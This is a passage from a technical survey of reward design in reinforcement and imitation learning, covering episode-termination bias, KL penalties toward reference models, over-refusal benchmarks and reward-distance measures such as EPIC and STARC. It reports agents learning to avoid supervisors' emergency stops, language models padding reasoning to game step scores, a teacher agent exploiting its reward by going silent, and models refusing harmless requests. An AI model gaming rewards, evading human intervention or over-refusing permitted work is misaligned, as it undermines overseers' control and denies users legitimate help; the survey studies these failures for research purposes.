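Jena and colleagues recommend the mixed formula, which they call a *neutral* reward function. Suppose a perfect discriminator gives R for the demonstrator's actions and −R for all others. One step from the goal, an agent that keeps stepping away and back receives −R + γR − γ²R + … = −R/(1 + γ), which is always less than the R for finishing. An agent that ends the episode with a wrong action gets −R instead of R, so it gains nothing by quitting either.

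This argument assumes an accurate discriminator and an agent that can already follow the demonstrator, so it doesn't apply to the start of training, when the mixed formula is mostly negative. The mixed formula had the best success rate, or tied for it, on all five grid tasks. Some of the margins are small, though. Each rate comes from 60 runs, so the difference between 97% and 93% is two or three runs.

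The formula did far worse on simulated walking robots. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared eight reward formulas on six control tasks, using a scale on which about 1 matches the demonstrator. With the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, the mixed formula scored 0.01 or less on three tasks where the robot had to avoid falling, while the always-positive formula scored between 1.01 and 1.10. On the two tasks where episodes can't end early, all eight formulas scored between 0.89 and 1.11. The contrast suggests that the end of the episode caused the failures.

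The size of a constant matters as well as its sign. One of the formulas, e to the power D, gives a reward of at least 1 per step whatever the agent does, and at most about 2.7. It failed on one of the three falling tasks and scored only 0.24 and 0.56 on the other two. Wang suggests that survival bias may be less widespread than researchers had thought and termination bias more common. But four of the six tasks end when the robot falls, so this could reflect the choice of tasks. The algorithm mattered too. On a two-legged walking task, the mixed formula scored 0.32 with PPO but imitated the demonstrator well with TD3.

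### Fixed lengths and deliberate bias

A designer can also make every episode the same length. *TW-CRL* (2025) describes a set-up in which an agent that reaches the goal stays there until the last step, and an agent that gets into a position with no way to the goal is stuck until then. If the delivery robot's episodes always last 100 steps, a penalty of 0.2 per step subtracts 20 from every policy's score. Delivering scores −15 and doing nothing scores −20, so the robot delivers. With a bonus of 0.2 per step instead, delivering scores 25 and doing nothing scores 20, provided the bonus continues after the delivery.

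Fixed lengths also fit the theory better, because the proofs that these reward formulas make an agent match the demonstrator assume episodes of equal length. Human demonstrations rarely have equal lengths. In two of Orsini and colleagues' tasks, the agent always acted for 200 steps, but the people stopped when they thought they had finished, and some took more than 200. The agent may then be unable to match them exactly and may have to make similar movements at a different speed.

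Termination bias can be useful when success is the only way to end an episode early. Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, warn that robots with positive learned rewards may "stay alive" and never complete a manipulation task. They cap the learned reward and subtract its maximum, so that it is always negative. This would be risky if failure could also end the episode, because a robot would then have a reason to fail, for example by dropping an object.

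### When a person ends the episode

The same problem can arise when a supervisor presses an emergency stop. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) started with a policy copied from demonstrations of a simulated lunar lander, then trained it further with emergency stops. In one test they added no penalty for being stopped, so the policy should have stayed as it was. But they treated each stop as the true end of the episode, with no value after it. The agent learned to avoid stops above all else, and its rate of successful landings collapsed.

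They solve this by treating a stop as a *truncation*, an interruption of a task that could have continued. With a penalty of 1 for a stop, the learner's estimate for the step is −1 + γV(s′) instead of −1, where V(s′) is the estimated value of continuing from the next state. The agent still receives the penalty, but it no longer loses everything that would have followed.

Handling the end of an episode correctly doesn't give an agent a goal it lacks. An agent that learned only to avoid stops often hovered away from the ground, where nobody had a reason to stop it. In one test it landed successfully 62% of the time, compared with 99% for an agent that was also penalized for departing from the original policy. When the stops came 32 steps late, the first agent's success rate was 1% and the second's was still 99%.

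### Padding and cutting short written answers

Language models can exploit the same arithmetic when a learned model scores each step of their reasoning, because they choose when to stop writing and therefore how many scores they collect. The scoring model is usually trained on labelled steps rather than demonstrations.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) added positive step scores to a reward for correct answers to mathematics problems. A small model's accuracy fell from 24.9% to 11.2%, whereas rewarding correct answers alone raised it to 30.6%. The model had learned to add useless steps, some just a single word or an emoji. In one example, such steps scored between 0.12 and 0.20. At 0.13 each, 40 of them would earn 5.2, more than the 5 that a correct answer earned in the main experiments.

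One of their remedies subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero. With a threshold of 0.9, a good step scoring 0.98 gets a reward of 0, and a useless one scoring 0.13 gets −0.77. Another remedy rewards each step with its score minus the next step's score, so the total depends only on the first step's score, however many steps follow. Using both remedies raised accuracy to 31.4%, so their main benefit was preventing the damage. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) reports similar padding when a model is rewarded for everything before its first error, and reduces the padding by not rewarding the last part of that text.

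Overcorrecting produces answers that are too short. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that subtracting an average step score from every step penalised answers with more steps, and the model learned to put everything into one very long step. Judging an answer by its worst step instead of the sum of its step scores worked better, since adding more good steps then doesn't raise the score. Even then, a model trained only on step scores eventually began to reply with "Thank you." or nothing, because the scoring model gave these replies high scores even though no solution followed. Adding a reward for correct answers on a tenth of the training problems kept training stable and gave the best results.

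## Penalising language models for departing from demonstrated text

Developers commonly train a language model on example answers before they train it with rewards. In the first stage, *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce answers that people or other models wrote. Reinforcement learning comes next, sometimes followed by a further stage of learning from other models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) calls this sequence the standard paradigm.

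During reinforcement learning, the developer often subtracts from the reward a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from the *reference model*, usually a copy saved after fine-tuning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without this penalty, the language model may exploit errors in the reward, which usually comes from a second model trained on people's preferences. Like the robot's garden penalty, this penalty comes from demonstrations, so it can also change the task. But it penalises any answer more the less probable that answer was under the reference model, rather than marking particular behaviour as forbidden.

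### The best policy under the penalty

The usual penalty is the KL divergence. For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, and π₀(y) the reference model's probability of giving it. Training aims to

maximise Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

Here β is a penalty weight, not the rationality parameter of earlier sections. A higher penalty weight makes behaviour follow the reward less closely, while a higher rationality parameter has the opposite effect.

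*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum in a few lines. The probabilities must sum to 1, so the derivation adds a multiplier μ for that condition and sets the derivative for each answer to zero:

r(y) − β[ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1] + μ = 0

Both β and μ are the same for every answer, so solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

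where Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all answers. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Probability with β = 3 | Probability with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 90% | 1 | 85% | 10% |
| Less common | 9.9% | 2 | 13% | 3% |
| Rare | 0.1% | 10 | 2% | 87% |

Which weight is better depends on whether the rare answer's score of 10 is correct. If it is, a model that always gave that answer would earn 10, while the model with β = 3 earns 1.3 on average, a task loss of 8.7. If the 10 is a scoring error and the rare answer is worthless, the model with β = 1 gives a worthless answer 87% of the time. The penalty is the same in both cases, because it depends only on how probable the answer was before.

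Only the ratio of reward to the penalty weight β matters, so β means little without the scale of the rewards. When a program checks answers, *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value and treats 1 as a stress test. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if the reference model is right only some of the time, the best policy under the penalty still gives some wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the reference model is right half the time, the best policy is wrong 27% of the time with β = 1 but only about once in 70 billion answers with β = 0.04.

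### The penalty as a prior

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence from the reward, and the trained model is the posterior. With β = 1, the prior favours the common answer over the rare one by 900 to 1. The evidence favours the rare answer by e⁹, or about 8,100 to 1, so the posterior favours the rare answer by about 9 to 1.

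This interpretation justifies the penalty even when the reward is perfect. Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward, so a model asked for a hundred stories would write the same one each time. Korbak and colleagues call this *distribution collapse* and cite repetitive or less fluent text in translation, summarisation and code generation. Szepesvári's argument showed that a fixed reward can't make a random mix of answers the only best policy, but a KL penalty can, because it penalises an answer more the more often the model gives it.

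The Bayesian view also allows targets other than exp(r/β). A developer who wants no curse words can ban them outright, like a hard constraint in Scobee and Sastry's model. Banning the rare answer in the table would leave the others at 90.1% and 9.9%, whatever the banned answer's reward.

Korbak and colleagues argue that the recipe succeeds because it stays close to a target distribution, not because it maximises reward, since methods that do only the former also work well. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives a reason to doubt how much the explicit penalty contributes: compared with stopping training at the same KL divergence, it reports, adding a penalty raised the learned score but not the true reward. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian view offers little help in choosing β. The view also takes the reward as given. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through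 a Bayesian Lens* (2026) extends this view to individual steps by replacing r with the expected future reward of each action.

### Staying close to an imitation

Multiplying a probability of zero by exp(r/β) leaves it at zero. If the reference were a trusted person who would never give the rare answer, no reward could make the trained model give it. In practice the reference is a model of that person, learned from a limited number of examples. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a careful imitator must leave some probability on things the person would never do, because it hasn't seen enough to rule them out. Reinforcement learning can then amplify that probability. The 0.1% in the table could come entirely from this kind of uncertainty.

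The problem arises partly because KL divergence is not symmetric. Training an imitator reduces KL(person ‖ imitator), and the penalty limits KL(agent ‖ imitator). Neither limits KL(agent ‖ person), which is infinite if the agent ever does something the person never would.

The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the demonstrations and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that predicts the person well, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and then pursues the reward. The demonstrations fit both programs equally well, so if the second is 20 bits longer, it has at least 2⁻²⁰, about a millionth, of the first one's weight. An agent can therefore start earning nearly maximal reward after the event for a total penalty of about 14 *nats*, the unit of KL divergence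 with natural logarithms. The limit on this penalty doesn't grow with how long the agent acts.

The extra length depends mainly on how hard the reward and the event are to describe. More demonstrations help only by using up the simple events, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly.

The experimenters tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a conversation with another copy of Mixtral, which played the student. The agent received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive each student reply sounded. It had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation instead of a penalty with a fixed weight. With every fixed weight they tried, either the reward outweighed the penalty or the agent never learned.

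When allowed 20 nats of KL divergence from the reference model, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5, and keeping exchanges short left room for more of them. Most of the KL divergence came in the first few silent turns, after which the reference model also predicted silence. With 10 nats, the teacher did so less consistently. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

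A budget of 10 nats lets an agent make a pattern certain if the reference model produces it in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers respond to friendly remarks with repeated silence even that often, so the agent probably diverged more from people than from the model imitating them. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent, although the average divergence per word was lower. They therefore advise developers to monitor the total divergence rather than the average.

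The experiment supports the claim that an agent can redirect an imitator into a simple pattern while incurring only a small penalty. It doesn't test the theorem, which concerns an imitator that no computer could run. It covers only one task and seven training runs, one of which the experimenters discarded because the agent had learned too little.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic reference. Suppose one plausible model of the person gives the three answers probabilities of 90%, 9.8% and 0.2%, and another gives them 90%, 10% and 0%. Averaging the two models gives the reference probabilities in the table. Taking the lower value for each answer instead gives 90%, 9.8% and 0%, so no reward can make the agent give the rare answer. The missing 0.2% is the chance that the imitator asks for help. If the true model of the person is among those considered, an agent that stays within a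 KL limit of this reference also stays within that limit of the person. Nobody yet knows how to compute such a reference for a large model, so the proposal remains untested.

On the forum LessWrong, one participant in *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* expects the penalty to keep sentences natural without limiting the plans they express. Another, responding to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, suspects that strange behaviour with a low KL divergence would still look strange in a summary. Neither reports an experiment, but the second idea would be easy to test on the silent teacher.

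### Rewards with extreme errors

The teacher's reward for each reply could not exceed 1. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies scores with no upper limit. It writes the score as U = V + X, where V is the answer's real usefulness and X is the scoring error. The outcome depends on whether the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

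The proof sets the probability of scoring above some high value t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average score, because each such score is more than t. The table shows the KL cost for c = 10. The reference model scores above x with probability 1/x³ in the heavy-tailed case and e⁻ˣ in the light-tailed case.

| Change to the policy | Cost with heavy tail | Cost with light tail |
|---|---|---|
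| Scores above 1,000 occur 1% of the time | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| Scores above 100,000 occur 0.01% of the time | 0.0024 nats | 10 nats |

When the scores have a heavy tail, the agent can make the same gain with a penalty as close to zero as it likes by choosing answers with rarer and more extreme scores. If those scores are errors, its answers are on average no more useful than the reference model's. The heavy tail also makes Z infinite for every β in the formula for the best policy, so there is no best policy, and another policy can always score higher.

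Kwa and colleagues prove that if usefulness and error are independent and both light-tailed, and usefulness has no upper limit, reducing β can make the answers arbitrarily useful. Independence is a strong condition. In one of their examples, the score is noisy only for moderately useful answers and exact for all others. The errors average zero at every level of usefulness, but the very highest scores still go mostly to moderately useful answers whose scores were inflated by error.

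To see which case applies in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models, using 30,000 random texts and, for the larger model, 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for texts that the larger model overrated. Producing the best of these 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out worse errors.

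Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on learned rewards works as well as it does. Capping the reward would prevent the failure caused by heavy-tailed reward errors, but could create a new error. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid very large losses.

### Changing the penalty, the reference or the reward

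Another option is a penalty that charges more for making rare answers common. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) credits Huang and colleagues with showing that the χ² divergence gives guarantees that KL divergence can't. It replaces the logarithm with a ratio:

χ² = Σ π(y)²/π₀(y) − 1

In the heavy-tailed example, the χ² penalty is about 100,000 for scores above 1,000 and 10 million for scores above 100,000, so it rises rather than falls as errors become more extreme. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) studies Rényi divergences, another family of penalties, using rewards that the experimenters deliberately made heavy-tailed. Like Kwa and colleagues, it reports that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

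Some developers weaken the penalty by moving the reference. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model being trained, so that the model can keep improving. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that k rounds of training with these resets at weight β should have the same optimum as one round at β/k. In the three-answer example with β = 3, the rare answer would have a probability of 2% after one round, 27% after two and 87% after three. In the paper's experiments, however, resetting the reference gave a higher true reward than one round with a weaker penalty, which the formula doesn't predict. The paper attributes the difference to the path that training takes.

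*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) corrects the reward instead, by training a reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers. With an ordinary reward model, policies performed much better when trained with a KL penalty than without one. With the pessimistic model, the penalty was unnecessary and excluded some good policies far from the reference.

### Refusals that spread to harmless requests

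Demonstrations can also teach too much caution. A model that learns from examples of refusing dangerous requests may refuse harmless ones that sound similar, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. Like the robot that stays at home, it then performs worse at its task without violating any constraint.

A KL penalty can preserve a reference model's tendency to refuse harmless questions. Suppose the reference model refuses one such question 95% of the time, and the reward is 1 for answering and 0 for refusing. With a penalty weight β of 1, the best policy still answers only 12.5% of the time, while with β = 0.2 it answers 89% of the time. If the reward model scores both replies equally, the refusal rate stays at 95% whatever the weight. Developers therefore need to reward answers to harmless questions. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes one way to do this, a reinforcement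 learning environment designed to reduce excessive refusals after fine-tuning.

Two common benchmarks for over-refusal are XSTest and OR-Bench. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses 214 safe prompts from XSTest and 962 from OR-Bench. Another language model labels each reply as an answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and the over-refusal rate is the share of replies with either refusal label. *PowerBench* (2026) notes that, on both benchmarks, models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more safe ones. This pattern could arise because refusals spread from one kind of request to the other, or because some developers prefer stricter models.

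A high refusal rate doesn't always come from the model itself. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 failed to answer 23.6% of prompts on a harder version of OR-Bench. A separate filter blocked 17.4%, and the model refused 6.2%. The rate also depends on how refusals are counted. Across a larger set that also included harmful prompts, GPT-5 mini's refusal rate was 32.8% when measured by searching for typical refusal openings and 20.9% when the whole reply was judged. The rates differed because the model often opened with such a phrase and then answered.

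These figures show that excessive refusal persists in 2026, but not how much of it comes from demonstrations. Measuring that would require training two models on data that differed only in its examples of refusal.

### How far current training uses the penalty

In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that every leading language model was trained with a KL penalty. Since then, several developers have dropped it, mainly where a program can check the answer. *DAPO* (2025) removed it because a model learning long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. It also replaced the learned reward with a check of the final answer. *Olmo 3* (2025) leaves the penalty out too, describes this as common practice, and reports no over-optimisation or instability as a result. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists a KL weight of 0, and none of the five training runs in *What RL on Expert-Built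 Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) had a KL term.

Other papers keep the penalty for some purposes. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) uses a corrected estimate of the divergence but says that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) recommends the penalty when training on human preferences collapses early, and uses a weight of 0.001 in its tests. *Scaling Up RL* argues that the penalty still helps fine-tuned models, although removing it suits models that have had no fine-tuning.

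In *APO* (2025), a model that works with images and text learned mathematical reasoning faster without the penalty, but its performance later began to fall. With the penalty, it improved more slowly but did better on general benchmarks throughout.

A KL term may also keep the model close to other models instead of its demonstrations. In the final training stage described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model writes its own answers, and training minimises a weighted sum of its KL divergences from more than ten expert models. Those experts have already been through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the model can also copy any ways they have learned to exploit reward errors.

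## Comparing learned and intended penalties without training an agent

The most direct way to check a learned penalty is to train an agent with it and see what the agent does. But training can be slow, and in the real world it can be dangerous. The results can also be misleading, because an agent may behave badly if training failed, even when the penalty is fine. A designer could instead measure how far the learned reward is from the intended one, using only the two reward functions and a sample of situations.

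Average numerical error is a poor measure of whether a learned penalty changes the agent's task. Suppose the intended penalty on the garden is 3, which gives the delivery robot totals of 7 for the garden, 8 for the road and 0 for staying at home. If the learner doubles every total, the errors are as large as 8, but the robot still takes the road. If the intended penalty is 2.1 and the learner infers 1.9, the error is only 0.2, but the garden's total rises from 7.9 to 8.1 and the robot uses the garden instead of the road. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point in general. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant can make the error as large as you like without changing how the reward ranks policies. A reward very close to zero and its negative hardly differ numerically, but they rank policies in opposite orders.

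### EPIC

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first removes any potential-based shaping, which can't change the best policy. For a move from state s to state s′ by action a, the cleaned reward is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

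where S, S′ and A are states and an action drawn independently at random. To see why this works, add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward and let m be the average potential. The four terms then change by

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), γ(γm − Φ(s′)), −(γm − Φ(s)) and −γ(γm − m)

and these add up to zero.

The next step is to calculate the Pearson correlation ρ between the two cleaned rewards over a sample of moves, and convert it to a distance:

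D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 if the rewards rise and fall in exact proportion, 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites. Correlation does not depend on scale, so doubling every reward no longer counts as an error.

For the same reason, the comparison has to use the task reward minus the penalty, not the penalty alone. Penalties of 1 and 3 on the garden are proportional, so the distance between them is 0, even though only the larger one keeps the robot on the road. Subtracting each from the task reward gives totals that are no longer proportional.

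### The robot's distances

The robot's job is a single choice that always starts at home and ends the episode, so there is no shaping to remove and the Pearson distance applies directly to the totals. Give the three options equal weight. The intended totals average 5, and they differ from that average by 2, 3 and −5. With a penalty of 1, the totals are 9, 8 and 0, which differ from their average by 3.33, 2.33 and −5.67. The correlation is

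ρ = (2 × 3.33 + 3 × 2.33 + 5 × 5.67) / √(38 × 48.67) = 0.977

which gives a distance of 0.11. The table repeats the calculation for other penalties.

| Learned penalty | Garden, road, home | Distance from intended totals | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on the garden | 9, 8, 0 | 0.11 | Garden |
| None | 10, 8, 0 | 0.15 | Garden |
| 2.4 on the garden, 7.2 on being outdoors | 0.4, 0.8, 0 | 0.20 | Road |
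| 30 on the garden | −20, 8, 0 | 0.75 | Road |
| 3 on the garden, 9 on being outdoors | −2, −1, 0 | 0.95 | Stay home |

The two penalties with the smallest distances send the robot through the garden. Staying at home scores so much lower than either delivery that it largely determines the correlation, so swapping the order of the two deliveries hardly changes the result.

A small enough distance does guarantee the right choice. On this job, the road stays best for any totals within about 0.057 of the intended ones, which is the distance at which it first ties with the garden. But that threshold depends on the options. Suppose the robot could also throw the parcel in the canal, for a total of −100 under either penalty. The distance for the penalty of 1 then falls from 0.11 to 0.009, but the robot still goes through the garden.

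The penalty of 30 has the opposite problem, since its distance is large but the robot takes the road. Gleave and colleagues give a reason to count such differences. If a user prefers A to B to C, and the learner concludes A to C to B, the agent will go to A either way. But if A becomes unreachable, the agent will go to C, the user's least favourite. Similarly, if the road closes, a robot with a penalty of 3 will use the garden and one with a penalty of 30 will stay at home. The second robot is right if the owner meant a ban. A ban has no finite total penalty, so the designer has to choose a number to represent it, and the distance depends on that number. If the designer had chosen 30, the penalty of 3 would be the one at a distance of 0.75.

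*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) describes a range of measures, from weak to strong. The weakest, the *best-response distance*, is the true reward lost by taking the action that the learned reward ranks highest. In intended totals, it is 1 for the penalty of 1, 8 for the last row of the table and 0 for the penalty of 30. It is the right measure if the designer cares only about this choice on this job. But for a longer task, finding the best policy under the learned reward usually requires training an agent, which the designer was trying to avoid.

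### What a small EPIC distance guarantees

Gleave and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much true reward an agent can lose by following the best policy for the learned reward:

loss ≤ 16K‖R‖D / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward, and K measures how poorly the sample covers the moves that the two best policies make. If either policy makes some move ten times as often as it appears in the sample, K is at least 10.

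This limit can be very loose. On a grid with 100 positions and four actions, sampling every combination of start, action and destination equally can make K as high as 40,000. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of −1 or 1, no policy can lose more than 20, so the limit is informative only if D is below about 0.000003. If each action has one certain result, only 400 of those combinations are possible. Sampling only these reduces K to at most 400, but D must still be very small, below about 0.0003, for the limit to be informative.

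In experiments, EPIC was more informative than this limit suggests. Gleave and colleagues tested it in a simulated maze where the agent had to go around a wall. A reward learned from numerical labels was at a distance of 0.04 from the true reward, and one learned from comparisons between trajectories was at 0.07. Agents trained on these two rewards scored about −5.5, while an agent trained on the true reward scored −5.2. Two rewards learned by adversarial inverse reinforcement learning were at distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and agents trained on them scored −27 and −31. The first two rewards also did much better than the other two when the wall was moved.

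The policies the adversarial method trained alongside its two rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze. A designer who watched only those policies would have thought the rewards were good.

### The choice of transitions

EPIC can miss an error in a place that the sample rarely includes. Gleave and colleagues showed this with a reward called Mirage. It matched the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it was higher than at the goal. Its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.017 on moves from a random policy, 0.00005 on moves from an expert, who had no reason to go near the spot, and 0.397 on a mixture of the two. An agent trained on Mirage scored −30.

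Demonstrations alone are therefore a bad sample for checking a penalty, because a careful demonstrator avoids the places where the penalty matters. The robot's penalty of 1 has a distance of 0 if the comparison includes only the road and staying at home, but a distance of 1, the maximum, if it includes only the garden and the road.

This problem also occurs more generally in reward learning. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model can have a low error on its data and still produce a policy that loses a lot of true reward, mainly because training moves the agent into situations that were rare in the data. The paper also proves that a low enough expected error rules out a large loss.

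Sampling too widely causes a different problem. EPIC draws its states independently, so many of the moves it evaluates are impossible. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward has never seen such a move, so the number it gives is likely to be arbitrary. Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the dynamics to keep the comparison close to moves that can happen:

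C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

S′ is now a state that the agent can reach from s in one step, and S″ is one that it can reach from s′. The Pearson distance is defined as before. Wulfe and colleagues found that, for learned rewards, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies significantly better than EPIC.

The last term can still include impossible moves, because S″ is one step from s′ but not necessarily from S′. Skalse and colleagues show that this kind of dependence can matter, using an example in which three states follow one another in a fixed cycle whatever the agent does. Two rewards that differ only on moves that never happen make all policies equally good, but the DARD distance between the rewards is above zero. They also point out that nobody had proved a limit on the loss for DARD.

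In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) study samples that are missing many moves. In an environment with eight states, they added random shaping to a constant reward and cleaned the result with EPIC's formula, repeating this 1,000 times. The cleaned reward for a given move should have been the same every time, and it was when the sample contained every move. Its standard deviation was 2.84 when about a third of the moves were missing and 7.36 when about three quarters were missing. EPIC's estimate divides by the number of moves in a complete sample, so some of the shaping remains when moves are missing.

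Their own distance, SRRD, averages over moves in the sample as far as possible and adds four terms to cancel the remaining shaping. SRRD and DARD were more stable than EPIC in the eight-state example, and SRRD did better than the other two across the paper's experiments on sparse data. But SRRD can't recover information about places missing from the sample, so it would not help a designer whose data never include the garden.

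### STARC

Skalse and colleagues wanted to define a distance that is small exactly when the possible loss is small. Their method, Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), has three steps.

1. Replace each reward with a standard version that is the same for all rewards differing only by shaping or by how they divide an action's average reward among its possible results.
2. Divide the standard version by its size, so that scale no longer matters.
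3. Measure the distance between the two results.

One formula for the first step is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)]

where S′ is the random result of taking action a in state s, and V is the expected return of some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random. Averaging over S′ removes differences in how a reward treats particular results, and V removes the shaping. On the robot's job, with a random policy and ordinary straight-line distance, STARC gives exactly twice the Pearson distances in the table.

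The STARC distance between two rewards is zero if and only if they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues also prove two limits on the loss. Let R₁ be the true reward and R₂ the learned one, and suppose that an agent switches from policy π₁ to a policy π₂ that is at least as good under R₂. Then

J(π₁, R₁) − J(π₂, R₁) ≤ U × (best return − worst return) × distance

where both returns are measured in R₁. There is also always some such switch that loses at least L × (best return − worst return) × distance. U and L are positive constants for a given environment. The first limit means that a small distance rules out a large loss, and the second means that a large distance always makes a large loss possible. Any other distance with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

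For the robot with a penalty of 1, the worst switch is from always taking the road to using the garden on eight trips in nine and staying at home on the ninth. Both policies score 8 under the learned totals, but the second scores 6.2 under the intended ones, a loss of 1.8, or 22% of the difference between the best and worst options. A robot that took the route with the highest learned total would lose 1. The guarantee is stricter because it also covers agents that improve under the learned reward without reaching its optimum.

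EPIC lacks both of these guarantees. Its limit on the loss depends on the size of the rewards, which can be large even when the best and worst policies earn almost the same. A loss that is small relative to the rewards may therefore be close to the most the agent could lose. EPIC can also give a positive distance between rewards that rank all policies identically.

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small random environments. The correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance that measured size the same way. A different measure of size raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, while one measure reduced the correlation for EPIC's cleaned rewards to 0.052.

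The distances are less reliable in large environments, where the designer has to estimate them from samples. In a simulated robot arm task, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a shaped copy of itself. The distance should have been 0, but the estimate was about 0.90. The estimate for the exact opposite of the true reward was 1.71. The estimates ranked all the test rewards correctly, so they could help a designer choose between candidate penalties, but not decide whether the best one is good enough.

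Nyanhongo and colleagues object that STARC needs V, which can take as much work to calculate as the training STARC is meant to replace. But V is calculated for a fixed policy, so the designer only has to evaluate that policy, not improve it.

STARC is also useful for proofs about learners. Skalse and Abate (2024) use it in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* and conclude that very small errors in the model of the demonstrator can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues' result was more encouraging, but they measured error in the reward's parameters and assumed that the demonstrator's behaviour varied smoothly with those parameters.

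### When the environment changes

STARC's guarantees hold for one set of dynamics. Recall the two penalties, one of 3 on every garden visit and one of 6 only on visits when the sprinklers are on. If the sprinklers run half the time, the STARC distance between the resulting totals is 0, but if they never run, only the first penalty keeps the robot out of the garden.

Skalse and colleagues recommend calculating the distance using the dynamics of the environment where the agent will work. This solves the problem if the designer knows those dynamics or can sample from them. DARD has a similar requirement, and Wulfe and colleagues intend it for physical settings where the dynamics are unlikely to change much after learning.

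EPIC removes shaping from the rewards without using the dynamics, and its limit on the loss applies to new environments as long as the sample covers the moves that the best policies make there. Hong and colleagues explain that no such limit can be tight in every environment, because some dynamics amplify even a small disagreement between two rewards. Changing the task requires a new calculation under any of these methods, because the totals include the task reward.

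### Ranking trajectories when no true reward exists

All three distances need an intended reward to compare with, so the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends them for datasets that contain true rewards. A designer who has the owner's true reward usually does not need to infer a penalty, so these distances are most useful in benchmarks, where the experimenter wrote the true reward and hid it from the learner.

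Outside benchmarks, Gleave and colleagues suggest learning several rewards by different methods and grouping those that are close together. They expect larger groups to be more likely to be right, since several methods reached a similar answer. This agreement is weaker evidence if the methods share a mistake. For example, five methods that all assume the demonstrator knew about the garden gate may all learn a ban that doesn't exist.

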